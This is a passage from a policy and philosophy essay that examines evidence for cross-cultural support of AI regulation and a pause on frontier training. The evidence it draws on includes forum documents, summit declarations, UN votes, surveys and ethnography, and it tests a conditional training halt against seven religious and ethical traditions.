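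The principles support the three demands unequally. Qiu and Cheng sort the principles into ten groups, and a campaigner for regulation could cite almost any of them. None of the groups is about slowing development. Someone could argue for a pause on grounds of safety, but the drafters haven't agreed to that argument.

### Four regional forums

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, looked for agreement outside the usual Western institutions. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, they analysed 327 policy documents and press releases that four forums issued between 2015 and 2024. A language model first sorted the texts by theme, and the researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes themselves.

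The researchers found that all four forums prioritize the same ten themes, including skills, jobs, gender equality and climate policy. The forums choose different tools, which the researchers call "functionally equivalent" because they serve the same purpose. The tools include sandboxes, in which a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision.

| Forum | Documents | How it would prevent biased AI | What it wants for data |
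|---|---|---|---|
| APEC (Asia-Pacific economies) | 72 | Sandboxes and pilot schemes | Free movement across borders |
| ASEAN (South-East Asia) | 85 | Safeguards when a system goes into use | Models that suit local languages and cultures |
| African Union | 99 | Closing the gaps in society that AI could widen | Control by the state where the data arises |
| G20 | 71 | Varied and representative training data | Free movement across borders |

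This is good evidence for Taylor's view that people can agree on a norm and give it different legal forms. Turobov and colleagues also say that the safety outcome is the same, but they studied what forums wrote, and a communiqué can't show whether a sandbox in Peru prevents as much discrimination as a safeguard in Malaysia.

The last column is even harder to describe as equivalence. If an American company wants to train a model on a Kenyan hospital's records, one approach favours letting the records leave the country and the other lets Kenya keep them. Turobov and colleagues accept that the two can't be merged into one policy, and argue that each is a rational response to a different economic position. They may well be right, but the policies can conflict even if both are rational.

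The forums also overlap more, and are less non-Western, than the report's emphasis on a "global majority" suggests. Indonesia, for example, belongs to APEC, ASEAN and the G20. The researchers show the forums' weight with a figure of 62 per cent of the world's output, which is APEC's share. APEC includes both the United States and China, the two countries whose rivalry the forums are supposed to escape.

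The African Union's documents mention digital transformation 66 times and AI risks 19 times, and risk isn't among the ten themes that all four forums share. The forums' governments mostly want to use AI more, and to do so fairly. Nobody asked them about a pause, so these priorities don't show that they oppose restraint, but an envoy who opened the case for a pause with human extinction would be raising a subject far from their agenda.

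### What governments sign

The declarations a government signs are better evidence of what it accepts than the language it uses, because it can refuse to sign. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to the list in Greater Kashmir. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, and reported that the text contained no concrete commitments. More countries joined within days, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) puts the total at 89 countries and the EU.

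The list is probably longer partly because the declaration requires so little. The Arab News opinion article *Global AI governance at a crossroads* attributes both decisions to a consistent American position of accepting voluntary coordination but rejecting rules imposed from above.

The declaration is also an example of states signing a text without sharing reasons for it. It invokes a Sanskrit maxim that Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The maxim adapts a phrase from the Buddhist scriptures, in which the Buddha sends out his monks for the welfare and happiness of the many. An Indian Buddhist could find an internal justification there for sharing AI's benefits. The United States and China presumably signed for other reasons, and the declaration didn't require them to accept this one.

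In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026, however, the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected to the panel's existence, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United Nations record shows 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

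The Assembly voted 117 to 2 for the panel, but 72 of its 193 members took no part. The panel was also easy to support, because it writes reports on evidence and can't order anybody to do anything. The vote shows that most governments want scientific advice that doesn't come only from AI companies or the US government, but not how many of them would obey a regulator.

Some governments have also begun to form separate groups. In July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in China. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article that favours the American side, contrasts this with the G20 innovation ministers' September statement, which China's representatives also joined.

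| Text | Who accepted it | Who did not | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain | States shared aims |
| Vote on the UN panel, February 2026 | 117 countries | United States and Paraguay against; 2 abstained; 72 did not vote | Appoints 40 experts |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | The remaining countries, for whatever reason | Describes voluntary initiatives |
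| Shanghai agreement, July 2026 | 29 countries | United States, among many others | Founds an organisation |
| G20 ministers' statement, September 2026 | Ministers from China, India, Japan, the EU and others | No refusal reported | Backs innovation and workforce training |

No government is known to have accepted a limit on training AI models by endorsing any of these texts. The texts give some support to multistakeholder governance and a little to regulation.

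### The Dialogue's two accounts of human rights

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the July 2026 meeting of the Global Dialogue, wrote a summary of it. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" on four points: AI holds promise for development, gaps in computing power and skills need to be closed, human rights should be respected throughout a system's life, and no government or company can govern AI alone.

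The third point is hard to reconcile with what governments said at the meeting. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, examines the national statements. The statement from the G77 and China does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and those from Türkiye and Japan do not mention human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all explicitly mentioned international human rights law. The paper concludes that governments are divided over the need for a rights-based approach, and that access to the technology is the more promising subject for an agreement.

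The omissions don't necessarily mean that these governments reject human rights. They had adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, which refers to human rights throughout, and a speaker with only a few minutes has to leave things out. Uruguay left human rights out of the statement it delivered for the G77 but included them in its own. Its diplomats evidently didn't object to human rights, and probably thought the coalition wouldn't agree on the wording or wanted to use its time for something else.

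Japan is on one side of the division and Uruguay on the other, so it doesn't separate the West from the rest. The division is also a reason for caution about the document study, in which 33 of 47 texts cite human rights law. Many of those texts come from companies, campaigners and professional bodies, and Qiu and Cheng think that non-state groups use the language of rights to gain influence over the debate. Counting their texts together with those of governments will make governments look keener on rights than they are.

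Most groups other than governments put safety first in their written submissions, but these submissions came from people who chose to write, so they aren't a sample of the public. Campaigners later pressed for a more rights-based second session in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that campaigners also had no seats on a separate AI commission, which the UN launched that week with heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

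The chairs gave little support to a pause. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian chair, called the risks "very real" but said governments should not "stop the innovation". The General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among all 193 members was "almost impossible". She wanted willing countries to protect children from AI without waiting for the others. That approach is practical for a rule that a country can apply at home, but it works less well for a halt, which a single unwilling country with enough chips could defeat.

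### What survey questions ask

Governments rarely ask their citizens before signing international agreements, so surveys are the main evidence of what publics accept. Two large surveys from 2025 are a good starting point, although the interviews for both ended more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Seventy per cent said AI needs regulation, and only 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate. About three-quarters expected international laws to play a part. This is the most direct evidence that publics outside the West also want international rules.

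Agreement that regulation is needed is still weak evidence of support for any particular rule. The question "Is regulation needed?" doesn't specify a cost, an enforcer or a penalty, so a Nigerian who wants protection from fraud and a German who wants a ban on face recognition can both say yes. The survey also used online panels. These leave out few people in Germany, but Nigerians who are online tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the rest of the population.

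For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 people outside the United States, whom they trust to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. If a treaty let the United States and China appoint every inspector, most people in most of these countries would doubt both from the start.

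Pew's medians weight Greece and India equally, so they describe a typical country, not a typical person. China isn't among the 25 countries. Trusting a government to regulate *effectively* is also different from believing it has the right to. A Kenyan could think the EU is very competent and still not want it to govern Kenya.

Polls about slowing AI development are largely American, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and developing it quickly with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 Americans about superhuman AI, and 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

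Neither result shows majority support for a pause. Gallup's respondents accepted slower development in exchange for safety rules, which supports regulation. The institute's question is more relevant, but its result combines people who want a halt until some condition is met with people who want a permanent ban, as does the institute's Statement on Superintelligence. The institute also campaigns for the position that its poll found support for. A fairer question would name a specific drawback, such as a two-year delay in new medicines, and say whether other countries would have to stop too. On both points, traditions gave their adherents reasons to refuse a pause.

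### People who discuss, and people whom others describe

Surveys record what people think before anyone has argued with them. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, tries to make its Global Dialogues more like a conversation. In each round, about a thousand people from several dozen countries answer questions online, write opinions in their own words and vote on what others have written. The organisers can then look for statements that win support across countries, religions and age groups, as well as those with the most support overall.

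This method suits an overlapping consensus better than a poll does, because participants can give their reasons and others can reject those reasons while accepting the conclusion. But a thousand people across sixty countries averages fewer than twenty per country, too few to represent Indonesia, let alone Indonesian Muslims. The participants all have internet access and time to spare. They also react to one another's sentences and don't argue for long, so the method falls well short of the dialogue An-Na'im had in mind.

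The project found that participants tend to say they trust their AI chatbot more than their elected representatives. People probably trust things that are polite and useful to them, and this doesn't justify letting chatbots govern. But the finding is a problem for every demand that relies on governments, because regulators can't assume that the public will trust them.

Ethnographic evidence is the least directly related to AI but covers tradition in the most depth. In a 2019 article in *Current Anthropology*, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality consists of rules for cooperation. They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies from every inhabited region for seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already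 possess. In 961 of the 962 passages that recorded a moral judgement of such behaviour, people considered it good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a display of dominance.

That is impressive support for the view that people everywhere share some values. The researchers chose societies that were unlikely to have copied one another, so the evidence is independent in a way that policy documents aren't. But the ethnographers were mostly outsiders who recorded what their informants, often men of high status, told them. Many people in a society that values deference to superiors may prefer less of it.

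The study measured whether people value each behaviour, but not which one they put first when two conflict. A freeze on training brings several of them into conflict. A government that stresses respect for possession would let the leading companies keep the models they have built, while one that stresses fair division would make them share. Helping one's group could mean getting ahead of China or protecting one's children from a catastrophe. All 60 societies could therefore approve of all seven behaviours and still be evenly divided over the freeze.

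### Publics and governments apart

Surveys and state practice conflict most clearly in the United States. The day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, American officials told the Security Council their government rejected centralised international control of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* presents the United States as the leading example of a country that didn't support the plan. Yet four in five Americans had told Gallup they would accept slower progress for the sake of safety rules.

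The two findings are compatible, since an American can want strict laws from Congress and none from an international body. But they rule out the claim that the American government opposes restraint because its people's values forbid it. Surveys can also test what other governments say about their people. If a minister in a developing country says that his people want access to AI and regard safety as a luxury for the rich, the Melbourne survey is a reason to doubt him, because it found widespread support for regulation in poorer countries too.

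Governments may know things that respondents don't, such as what a rule would cost or how a rival would react, so disagreement between them doesn't prove that the public is right.

### Tradition, income, exposure or trust

In Pew's figures, attitudes to AI don't seem to follow religious tradition. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Concern was much less common in Kenya, although all six countries are mostly Christian by heritage. South Korea had the lowest figure, 16 per cent.

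Researchers often explain such differences by culture. Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, attributes Japan's relaxed view of AI to a culture that stresses harmony and is used to robots, and African worries to colonial history and dependence on foreign technology. His evidence comes from 150 studies and reports from 2018 to 2023, limited to those in English. It consists of scholars' views about regional attitudes, to which few people in Japan or Africa contributed.

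Income predicts attitudes to AI somewhat better. In the Melbourne survey, 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. People with more to gain from a cheap doctor or tutor have good reason to be hopeful. But the online panels exaggerate the difference by an unknown amount, and South Koreans are unworried about AI even though their country is rich.

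How much people have heard about AI does not by itself explain their attitudes to it. Pew found that people in richer countries had generally heard more about AI, but Americans and South Koreans have both heard plenty and reach opposite conclusions. What people have heard may matter more than how much, since two well-informed people may know AI differently, one as a translation tool and the other as a reason for redundancies.

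Trust in government seems to best explain whom people would allow to regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 89 per cent of people in mostly Hindu India, 74 per cent in mostly Muslim Indonesia and 72 per cent in mostly Jewish Israel trusted their own country to regulate AI well. Greece was at the other end, with 22 per cent. Low trust needn't mean opposition to rules, since Greeks who distrust their own government might want the European Union to write them.

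These comparisons are rough because countries differ in many ways at once. India is more Hindu than Greece, but it is also poorer and younger and has a different government. To isolate the effect of tradition, a researcher would compare Hindus, Muslims and Christians of similar income in the same Indian cities, then compare each group with its fellow believers abroad. She would also have to ask respondents for their reasons, since a Muslim in Hyderabad might support a halt only because he fears for his job.

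## A worked test: a conditional halt on training the most capable systems

A halt on training is a good test of the procedure because it is the hardest of the three demands to justify across traditions. It stops developers before they have done any harm, and it makes whole countries wait for benefits because of a danger they didn't create.

A conditional halt is also no longer a fringe idea. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published principles for a US law, one of which would slow the most powerful models. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he favours forbidding companies to train or deploy models above a capability level set by a government agency unless they have appropriate safeguards. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capability tiers, under which a company would have to prove that it had protected itself against the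 risks of a tier before moving up to it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) had already outlined a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

### Filling in the template

The version to test borrows from these proposals:

*No developer may train a model more capable than the best one that existed when the halt began, until independent evaluators confirm that the developer has three safeguards in place.*

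| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Member states, which must bind every developer on their territory |
| What must they stop? | Training models above the ceiling; people may keep using existing models and training weaker ones |
| What triggers it? | It applies at once. Evaluators must approve any training run that uses more computation than the largest so far, and may stop a smaller run if the model becomes too capable |
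| When does it end? | For each developer, when evaluators confirm that thieves can't easily steal its models, that staff can see what a model is doing and shut it down, and that its models refuse to help make biological weapons |
| Who enforces it? | National regulators punish violations; all member states have an equal say in appointing the evaluators |
| Who bears the cost? | Each country bears its own |

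The ceiling is the hardest part to write. Nobody can measure a model's capability before training it, so most proposals limit computation, which inspectors can detect and count. Scholefield and colleagues list suggested thresholds for oversight from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. They add that any threshold will need regular revision, because better algorithms get the same result with less computation.

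A low training limit can also protect the leaders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, although the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times as many. A developer in Jakarta couldn't train an equivalent model, while anyone who already had one could presumably keep it. The ceiling in the table avoids this by starting at the frontier, but it needs a shared measure of capability, which doesn't exist yet. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark.

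The condition for resuming training requires specific safeguards rather than proof that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently give confident assurances of safety, so a halt that depended on such an assurance might never end. Inspectors can check security, monitoring and refusals on a developer's current models, though a developer could pass all three checks and still train something dangerous. Inspectors would also need real access, and Mowshowitz says that AI companies haven't fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

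The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times, so they could enforce a halt almost alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty that therefore begins with those two countries and lets others join later. But a halt that only two governments control would fail Forst's standard, whatever any particular tradition says about it.

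The test also assumes that the next generation of models, if developers train them without the safeguards, has a one-in-ten chance of killing millions of people, and that the safeguards would remove most of this danger. Geoffrey Hinton's published estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years concerns a worse event over a longer period.

### What each tradition would make of it

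The table uses four verdicts. A tradition *requires* the halt if people who accept its main premises and the assumed facts cannot reasonably refuse it. It *permits* the halt if it gives them a reason to support the halt but leaves them free to think it unwise, and *opposes* the halt if they cannot reasonably accept it. A tradition is *divided* if its recognised schools would reach different verdicts because they disagree about a premise.

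These entries are judgements, and most rest on reconstructed arguments. An entry should change if someone shows that a deciding premise is wrong.

| Tradition | Verdict | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Permits | Public authorities must protect the common good, but believers may disagree about practical means |
| Islamic | Divided | Preventing harm comes before securing benefits, but jurists dispute whether an uncertain harm is enough to forbid a lawful act |
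| Confucian | Permits | Rulers answer for harm they could have prevented, and use discretion about how to prevent it |
| Buddhist | Divided | Compassion calls for restraint, but Buddhists dispute whether a government may compel it |
| Hindu | Permits | A ruler must protect the weak, but holding the world together can also mean carrying on with one's work |
| African (Ubuntu and Wiredu) | Permits | Nobody may put others' lives at risk without their consent, but people who would lose by waiting need a say too |
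| Indigenous (consent and trusteeship) | Permits | Trustees may not risk losing everything for a quick gain, but their duty is mainly to their own people |

Five traditions permit the halt, two are divided, and none requires or opposes it. It is not surprising that none requires it, because choosing a particular policy to serve a value takes a judgement about means, and most traditions leave that judgement to rulers or to the believer's conscience.

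The Hindu entry is perhaps the easiest to dispute. A reader who gave more weight to Katir's confidence that the gods are steering the world might change it to "divided". The last row is based on arguments from a few peoples and could be wrong about hundreds of others.

### Three decision rules

The same table gives different answers depending on how one reads it.

The halt passes the strict rule only if every tradition requires it. None of the seven does, so it fails. But almost any law would fail too, including a speed limit of exactly 50 kilometres an hour, because no tradition requires it. No tradition requires unregulated AI training either, so a government that followed the rule could neither stop the companies nor decide to leave them unregulated.

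Under the lenient rule, the halt passes if no tradition opposes it, and none does. This rule is too easy to satisfy, since a law that made companies paint their data centres green would also pass. Leaving advanced AI entirely unregulated would still fail, though, because Leo XIV says governments must regulate it and Mencius would blame a ruler who didn't prevent the harm.

The halt meets the fair-cost rule if people in each tradition can support it for their own reasons and no group has an unanswered complaint about the burden it bears. The first condition is an overlapping consensus, and the second applies Forst's standard to the burden. A complaint is answered if the terms of the halt remove the loss, or if the people who bear it get a reason that the others would accept in their place.

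The halt passes the first half of the test for all seven traditions, since even the divided ones contain a school that could support it. It fails the second half because countries without leading developers would wait for the benefits of new models and get nothing in return, and its terms don't address that objection.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each row of the next table changes one feature of the original halt and leaves everything else as it was.

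| Version | Requires | Permits | Divided | Opposes | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Fair-cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original halt | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| No condition for resuming | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Fails | **Fails** | Fails |
| Compensation added | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Fails | Passes | **Passes** |
| Much smaller danger | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Fails | **Fails** | Fails |
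| Buddhism split into two schools | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | Fails | **Fails** | Fails |
| Weighted by adherents (four traditions) | 0% | 53% | 47% | 0% | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Under an unconditional halt like this, the Islamic entry changes from "divided" to "opposes", because the jurists' ruling would lapse once the training was safe. That one change reverses the result under the lenient rule. Supporters of a ban could reply that the danger won't disappear. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that there is no technical solution in sight for controlling AI vastly smarter than people. If that is true, a jurist could support a ban with no end date,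 but only because the facts had changed.

Compensation changes no verdict in the table of traditions, but it reverses the verdict under the fair-cost rule. The payment has to grow with the length of the halt. In the earlier example of an imaginary country, shared access and $500 million covered the cost of a two-year halt. If the halt lasted the whole decade, the country would lose its entire $5.5 billion gain from new models. Shared access would return $1.65 billion, so the country would need a payment of $3.85 billion to break even.

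In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group seriously propose a halt that long, one that could last a decade or more. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. People could keep using AI during the pause. But as the old chips disappeared, a developer in Jakarta would lose the chance to catch up, so this version would need more compensation than the one in the template.

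Money also can't compensate a patient who dies waiting for a new drug. The best answer is that a one-in-ten chance of mass death threatens that patient too, and researchers can keep using existing models to look for the drug. Companies have a weaker complaint, because a common halt also stops their rivals. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that when Anthropic delayed a model on its own, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

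The halt is much harder to justify to the patient if the danger is small. Suppose experts concluded that AI was about as likely to kill millions of people as an asteroid is. Al-Shatibi permitted acts that rarely lead to harm, so the Islamic entry would become "opposes". The Confucian entry would too, because rulers should make their people rich and would instead be withholding medicine to avert a very small risk. The Catholic and African entries would stay the same, because both traditions can support a halt on the grounds that developers exclude the people they affect, and that objection would be just as strong if the models were harmless.

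The most awkward check is to split Buddhism into two traditions. Nagarjuna allowed a king to punish offenders mildly, so his followers could permit the halt. Candrakirti thought even banishment did harm, and his followers would oppose any halt that a state enforces. Counting the two groups separately makes the lenient rule fail, although neither Buddhist views nor the facts about AI have changed. Islam could be split in the same way, because Ibn Hazm rejected blocking the means. His school has hardly any followers left, and letting it veto a treaty seems absurd.

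Weighting by adherents is meant to prevent that. There are very roughly 2 billion Muslims, 1.4 billion Catholics, 1.2 billion Hindus and 300 million Buddhists. The other three traditions are left out because no census counts the people who live by Confucian ethics or Ubuntu, and many of them, like many Indigenous people, are also Christians or Muslims. Of the 4.9 billion people counted, 53 per cent belong to traditions that permit the halt and 47 per cent to divided ones. Weighting doesn't change the result under any of the decision rules, since each depends on the position of every tradition, not on the majority of people. Weights would matter only if the lenient rule ignored small schools, and then a tiny minority's good argument would be rejected because of the group's size.

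The strict rule fails in every version. The lenient rule can fail just because of how the list is drawn up. The fair-cost rule's result changes only when the terms do, which is a good reason to prefer it. But it would also fail for Candrakirti's followers if they had their own row, so even a well-compensated halt has the support of most schools, not all.

### Methods from the study of moral uncertainty

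Philosophers have more sophisticated ways of combining moral views. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) discusses what people should do when they know the facts but not which moral theory is true. The best-known answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each possible action, a decision-maker multiplies her confidence in each theory by how good or bad the action is according to that theory, then adds up the results. She chooses the action with the highest total.

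A minister might be 95 per cent confident in a view that scores the halt at −1, or mildly bad, and give the other 5 per cent to a view that scores it at +100 because it prevents something terrible. Weighted by her confidence, the scores total −0.95 + 5, or 4.05, so on this method she should support the halt. Even at 1 per cent confidence in the second view, the total is just above zero. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises this method because a theory that hardly anyone believes can decide the outcome if its numbers are large enough. The scores are also hard to compare, since a Buddhist who counts suffering and a Catholic who thinks about dignity don't share a unit.

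Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament instead. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer a voting system in which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning. The majority can't be sure of getting its way, so it has a reason to compromise. Delegates who cared most about development might accept a halt in return for shared access, a deal close to the version with compensation.

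The compromise depends on the method used to reach it. If one proposal scores 10 with one delegation and 0 with another, and a second proposal scores 4 with both, adding the scores favours the first proposal by 10 to 8, while multiplying them favours the second by 16 to 0. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts the utilitarian and contractualist ideas behind such choices. Voting systems also involve trade-offs. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to moral theories, showing that any non-random voting system must either violate one of two reasonable conditions or let a single theory determine every result. The first condition is that if every theory ranks one option above another, the outcome does too. The second is that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on how the theories rank a third.

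These methods are designed for one person who is unsure what is right. A Muslim jurist doesn't divide his belief between Islam and Buddhism, and he is owed reasons he can accept, no matter how little confidence a minister in Oslo has in Islam. The parliament is still useful for finding terms that several sides might accept, as long as the real sides can then reject them.

### Whether to score traditions at all

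A critic could object that a one-word verdict is a poor summary of a thousand years of argument. Webb Keane warned against treating religions as rule books, and tabulating their verdicts is similar. The table also shows each tradition at only one moment, though traditions change, as Catholic teaching on religious freedom did. And whoever fills in the table chooses its rows, and in the Buddhist case that choice was enough to reverse a result.

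All this is true of the totals, and reporting that five of seven traditions permit a halt would not settle whether one is justified. The column of deciding premises is more useful because a specialist can see from it exactly what to correct. People who refuse to make such tables usually count anyway, but less openly. The Vatican, for example, claimed that the Rome Call represented most of humanity but gave no table, so critics had no deciding premise to dispute.

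### A checklist for claims of cross-cultural support

These questions should expose most weak claims:

1. What would someone have to stop doing, and when could they start again?
2. Do the traditions support the rule itself, or only a value that its supporters cite?
3. Which premise leads to the rule, and do adherents recognise it?
4. Who spoke for each tradition, and could they have said no?
5. What does the best opponent inside the tradition say?
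6. Does the claim count silence as support?
7. Would the result change if someone split a tradition in two or left one out?
8. What does the claim assume about the danger, and who would withdraw their support if that were wrong?
9. Who enforces the rule, who pays, and what answer do they get if they complain?

The opinion article in ABP Live says that "all traditions can affirm" that powerful technologies must remain guided by compassion, responsibility, humility and reverence for life. This claim fails at the first question because Casar, who wants a permanent ban, and Amodei, who wants to keep building, could both agree with it.

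Ecumenical News' *Disarmament of artificial intelligence message by Pope Leo backed by ecumenical groups* does not clearly pass the fourth question. The backing it describes includes a LinkedIn post by Peter Prove, who directs the international affairs commission of the World Council of Churches. He hopes the Pope can help to slow "this mad rush into the unknown", but one official's post isn't a decision by the Council's member churches. The article also quotes Dietrich Werner, the president of Globe Ethics, as saying that Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu and secular humanist traditions all have "ethical resources" relevant to technological power. This modest claim is almost certainly true, but a campaigner who cited it as support for a halt would fail the second question, because a tradition can have the resources to discuss a halt without supporting one.
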